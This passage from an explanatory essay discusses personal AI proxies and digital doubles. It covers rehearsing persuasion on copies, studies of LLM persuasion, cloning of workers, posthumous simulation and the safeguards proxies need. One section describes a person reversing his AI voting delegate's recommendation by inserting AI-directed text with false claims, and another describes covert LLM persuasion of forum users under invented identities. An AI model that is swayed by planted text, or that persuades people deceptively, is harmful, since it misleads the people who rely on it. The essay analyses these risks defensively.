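A court can also override a retention limit. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the conversations as evidence. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until late September, but it could not recover what it had erased before the order.

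## How a record or a trained proxy can be used against its owner

A thief who copies Nadia's log learns what she has done, for example that she asked a lawyer about divorce in March. With a copy of her proxy, the thief can predict what she would do, even in situations she has never been in. The thief could use it to estimate, for example, how much she would pay to keep her husband from finding out about the lawyer.

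Deleting the log protects Nadia from anyone who tries to read it later, but a copied proxy works without the log, and she can't change her habits the way she would change a stolen password. Wrong predictions can also hurt her. If an insurer raises her premium because of an entry in her log, she can check the entry and dispute it, but she has nothing to check if the insurer raises it because a model predicts that she will start smoking.

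### Rehearsing persuasion on a copy

A persuader with a copy of someone could try hundreds of messages on it and send the person only the one that worked best. A platform or a large advertiser might build the copy from records it already holds. A campaign could buy data, while a fraudster would have to steal a log or use public posts.

People already rehearse on AI copies of other people for friendly purposes. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast that some of his teams had built a "Dara AI" and present to it before they present to him, according to HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO*. Hostile rehearsal on a copy of a particular person is still only a fear, and most experiments on persuasion by language models test nothing similar. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed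 explicitly tailored messages to the recipient.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested tailored persuasion by having 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent was more persuasive than a human 64.4 percent of the time. The often-quoted figure of 81.2 percent higher odds is the same result, since 64.4 / 35.6 is about 1.81. The personal data came from a questionnaire, and GPT-4 had no proxy of its opponent to practice on. Because the comparison is with human debaters, the figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 has over them without personal data.

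*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this result with large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds about a political issue. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Giving them personal data, such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their initial opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

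Hackenburg's team also tested a technique that resembles rehearsal. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points. A fraudster wouldn't need much equipment, because the technique raised a model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

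However, the second model predicted the reactions of people in general. Giving it the participant's personal data improved the result by less than a point. Most of the benefit of trying out messages therefore did not require a copy of the individual, at least with models from May 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may make better use of personal data.

Researchers have already profiled people and tried to persuade them without their consent. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes comments from their discontinued experiment, in which they secretly used language models to argue with users of an online discussion forum. The models adopted invented identities, and the researchers used demographic profiles of the users. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment was over.

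The closest test of a copy's usefulness had a benign purpose, which was to predict how young smokers would rate messages about quitting. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 smokers who had each rated ten messages. A digital twin of each smoker received the person's profile and seven of the ratings, then predicted the other three. The best twins chose the exact rating on a five-point scale 45 to 49 percent of the time, compared with at most 39 percent for models without the earlier ratings. On a simplified three-point scale, the best twins were right 66 to 75 percent of the time.

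Seven ratings are very little data, so a persuader with a long log might do better. But Han and colleagues predicted what smokers thought of a message, not whether it helped them quit. They also didn't send anyone the message the twin rated highest, which is the step a manipulator would care about.

### How much a poor copy helps a persuader

A persuader can partly make up for a poor copy by trying more messages. Suppose the effects of possible messages on one person follow a bell curve, and the copy's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real effects. If the persuader tries *n* messages and sends the one with the highest prediction, its expected advantage over an average message is

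*r* × *m*ₙ

standard deviations, where *m*ₙ is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Messages tried on the copy | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | Perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

If a proxy's responses have a correlation of 0.2 with its owner's, testing a thousand messages on it is only slightly better than testing two on a perfect copy. At 0.5, a thousand tests are about as good as twelve on a perfect copy. A language model can write a thousand messages cheaply. The survey twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.2, but that figure measured how well the twins predicted differences between people. A persuader needs to predict how one person's response would differ from message to message.

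Simulated people also tend to be too easy to persuade. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites studies in which simulated readers exaggerated the effect of rewriting a headline and simulated customers expressed half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. If a copy exaggerates the effect of every message equally, a persuader can still use it to pick the best one, but the real response will be weaker than predicted. If it exaggerates the effect of some kinds more than others, a long search will tend to select those, and the real advantage will be smaller than in the table.

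A patient fraudster may not need a copy. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had any information about them.

### Doubles of workers

An employer that wants to build an AI copy of a worker usually already has years of the worker's messages and documents to use. A colleague with access to the same chats can build one too. In 2026 a Chinese project called Colleague Skill made this easy. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, developed it in under four hours. Zhou intended it for when a colleague quits and leaves behind "a mountain of unmaintained docs".

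*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works. The user enters a person's name and supplies chat logs, emails, documents or screenshots. A language model then writes one file on the person's working methods, such as what they check first when reviewing code, and another on how they communicate. An AI agent such as Claude Code can load both files as instructions. If the user objects that "he would not say that", the software records the correction and keeps the old version so the user can restore it.

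This requires no weight training and no cooperation from the person copied. The software also has settings for public figures and personal relationships, and people soon used the idea to make avatars of former partners and bosses, according to China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*. Zhou and colleagues write that copies based on private relationships need stronger protections for consent and privacy, but in practice the person who holds the chat history decides whether to ask for consent.

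It is unclear how good these doubles are. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a double faithfully models anyone, and they report no test of how well it does the person's job. Their project had about 18,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026, which indicates interest but doesn't measure use. The World of Chinese (2026) reports that some people consider the threat overblown.

Some companies have kept AI copies of employees who left. China Services Info describes a company in Shandong that kept an AI clone of an employee after he resigned. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Li Yao, a video editor, discovered after resigning that her former employer was using an AI copy of her voice in advertisements without her consent. She spends her evenings looking for these videos and reporting them, but new ones quickly replace those that are taken down.

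Such cases are easy to confuse with the much broader use of AI at work. According to a survey reported by Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 59.7 percent of Chinese companies use "digital employees" to some extent. Most of these systems may not be modeled on a particular person. Meta's tracking program likewise aimed to train general agents rather than doubles of its staff.

Chinese courts have given workers some protection against being replaced by AI. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou whose company dismissed him after AI took over his work. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to pay him 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of his severance. The ruling helps employees who lose their jobs to any kind of AI, but it wouldn't help someone like Li Yao, who left voluntarily.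 Caixin Global notes that workers also find it very hard to prove that a company trained a model on their data.

Workers have responded with tools of their own. One, called "anti-distillation.skill", turns the documents a worker must hand over into "correct but useless nonsense", while the worker keeps the real version. This may protect the worker's job, but it also deprives colleagues of information they need for ordinary work.

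### Doubles that executives and experts choose to have

Some people are happy to have an AI double. In The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the financial technology company Circle, describes training an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications. His more than 1,000 employees can consult it before bringing something to him. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky has a chatbot that holds about 100 conversations a day with people who want his advice.

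Allaire and Rachitsky chose to create their doubles, and the doubles save them time. An employee whose company clones her after she resigns has no such choice and may get nothing in return. The startup Sensay plans to let companies keep AI versions of departing employees as a kind of consultant. Whether this is good for the employee depends on whether she can refuse, what she is paid and whether she can later shut the double down.

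People don't always accept an authorized double in place of the person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his students meetings with his double. "They actually want to meet me," he said. Customers may feel the same way when an employer replaces a worker with a double.

### Impersonation and simulation after death

A criminal impersonating someone needs to fool the recipient, which can be much easier than predicting the person's decisions. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. A convincing face and voice can be enough for a single call. A stolen proxy would be more useful in a correspondence lasting weeks, because it could reproduce how the person jokes with a particular friend or puts off a request, but this use is still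 mostly hypothetical.

Meta applied in November 2023 for a patent on a system that would simulate people on its own platforms, and received it on December 30, 2025, according to Malwarebytes. The patent covers a language model trained on a user's posts, comments, chats, voice messages and likes. The model would respond to posts and private messages while the user takes a long break or after the user dies, and might also simulate audio and video calls. According to Mondaq, the training data could also include purchases, visits to physical locations and activity on other websites. These data are very close to the interaction log that a personal proxy would learn from, except that the platform would hold the log and run the proxy.

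*Want to live forever?* (Munis, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying the company has "no plans to move forward with this example". Microsoft also patented a chatbot based on a person's messages and social media posts, and said it had no plans to build it either. But smaller companies already offer simulations of the dead.

The patent presents an inactive account as a problem for other users' experience of the platform. The psychologist Elaine Kasket told Munis that this treats a user's death as "an engagement problem". The sociologist Sherry Turkle worries that mourners may never finish saying goodbye. A simulation that endorses a product or takes a side in a family quarrel could also wrong the dead person, who can no longer correct it. A proxy's owner could reduce this risk by deciding who may run the proxy after their death, and for how long.

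### Steering what the proxy learns

A platform that ranks what its users see could influence their proxies without hacking them, because the users' responses become the training data. It would need only a reason to care what the proxies do. No platform is known to have done this, and few people have a proxy yet. But Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research on recommenders that shaped people's preferences over time instead of adapting to them.

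An online shop might want its customers' proxies to buy its own brand of coffee. Suppose one customer likes this brand and a rival equally. If the shop shows her its own brand nine times as often, she will buy it more often, but a log that also records what she was shown will reveal that she chooses each brand at the same rate when she sees it.

The shop could hide its influence better by choosing what appears next to each brand. If its own coffee always appears beside one she dislikes, she might choose the shop's coffee 90 percent of the time. If the rival always appears beside her favorite, she might choose the rival only 20 percent of the time. The log accurately records her choices and all the alternatives, but a proxy that compares the two rates will rank the shop's brand far above the rival.

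A better model would take the alternatives into account, but it could compare the two brands only if the log connected them, for example if both had appeared beside the same third coffee. The shop can prevent any such connection. Recording her choices in other shops would help, and so would asking her which of the two brands she prefers.

### Steering what the proxy reads

Someone can also mislead a well-trained proxy through the text it has to judge. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Andrew Hall, who taught the Stanford class on voting agents, describes building a delegate to advise him on shareholder votes. On a controversial proposal at Microsoft, it recommended the vote he would have cast, for the reasons he would have given. Hall then took about ten minutes to reverse that recommendation by adding text aimed at the AI, including false claims about who supported the proposal.

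Hall tested only his own delegate and a second system that imitated a professional advisory firm. The second system was harder to mislead than an ordinary model, but he reversed one of its recommendations by changing how the proposal was presented. Anyone with access to a similar model could try the same thing when writing text for proxies to read.

Hall imagines a California election in 2028 in which campaigns have tested the wording of their ballot measures on the major AI models, as they now test slogans on focus groups. If three systems advised most voters, a campaign could study those three instead of persuading millions of people. Personal proxies would probably be more varied, but many would run on the same few models and might share their weaknesses. He suggests that a system should warn its user when a small change in wording reverses its recommendation.

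### Whether a proxy would protect its owner

Gwern wants a personal proxy rather than a general chatbot to screen its owner's messages for scams and propaganda, because he expects chatbots to serve the companies that own them, which profit from advertising and subscriptions. He also points out that an attack that works on a chatbot with fixed weights can be repeated, while a proxy that keeps learning could recognize it the second time.

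A daughter who screens her mother's calls is useful partly because she doesn't think like her mother. A perfect copy of someone who falls for phone scams would fall for them too. To protect its owner, a proxy has to know her affairs without sharing her weaknesses, so it can't simply imitate her.

Current proxies may predict individuals too poorly to be much use for rehearsing persuasion, since a poor copy gives the persuader only a small advantage. Poor accuracy protects workers less, because an employer may be satisfied with a double that handles routine tasks but gets the person's character wrong. A bad impersonation can also do more damage than a good one if people believe it.

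A proxy that predicts its owner's choices poorly can still protect her from some deceptive messages. To recognize a fake message from a bank, it mainly needs to know that she has no account there, which it can look up in the log. It would need to understand her better to judge whether a political message is manipulative or contains something she would want to know.

Even a proxy that filters scams well makes mistakes. If 20 of the 10,000 messages someone receives in a year are scams, a proxy that catches 95 percent of scams but also stops 2 percent of genuine messages will stop 19 scams and about 200 genuine messages. One scam will get through. A fraudster who steals the proxy could succeed far more often by testing scams on it until one passes. The owner should therefore have to confirm large payments some other way, such as by calling a number she already knows, even if the proxy has approved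 the message.

People can gain some protection without a proxy or a record. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who first played the part of a language model in training had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. If half of the people who didn't do this exercise were persuaded, about 37 percent of those who did it would be. The result was only just statistically significant, and the exercise also seemed to make people somewhat more resistant to legitimate donation requests.
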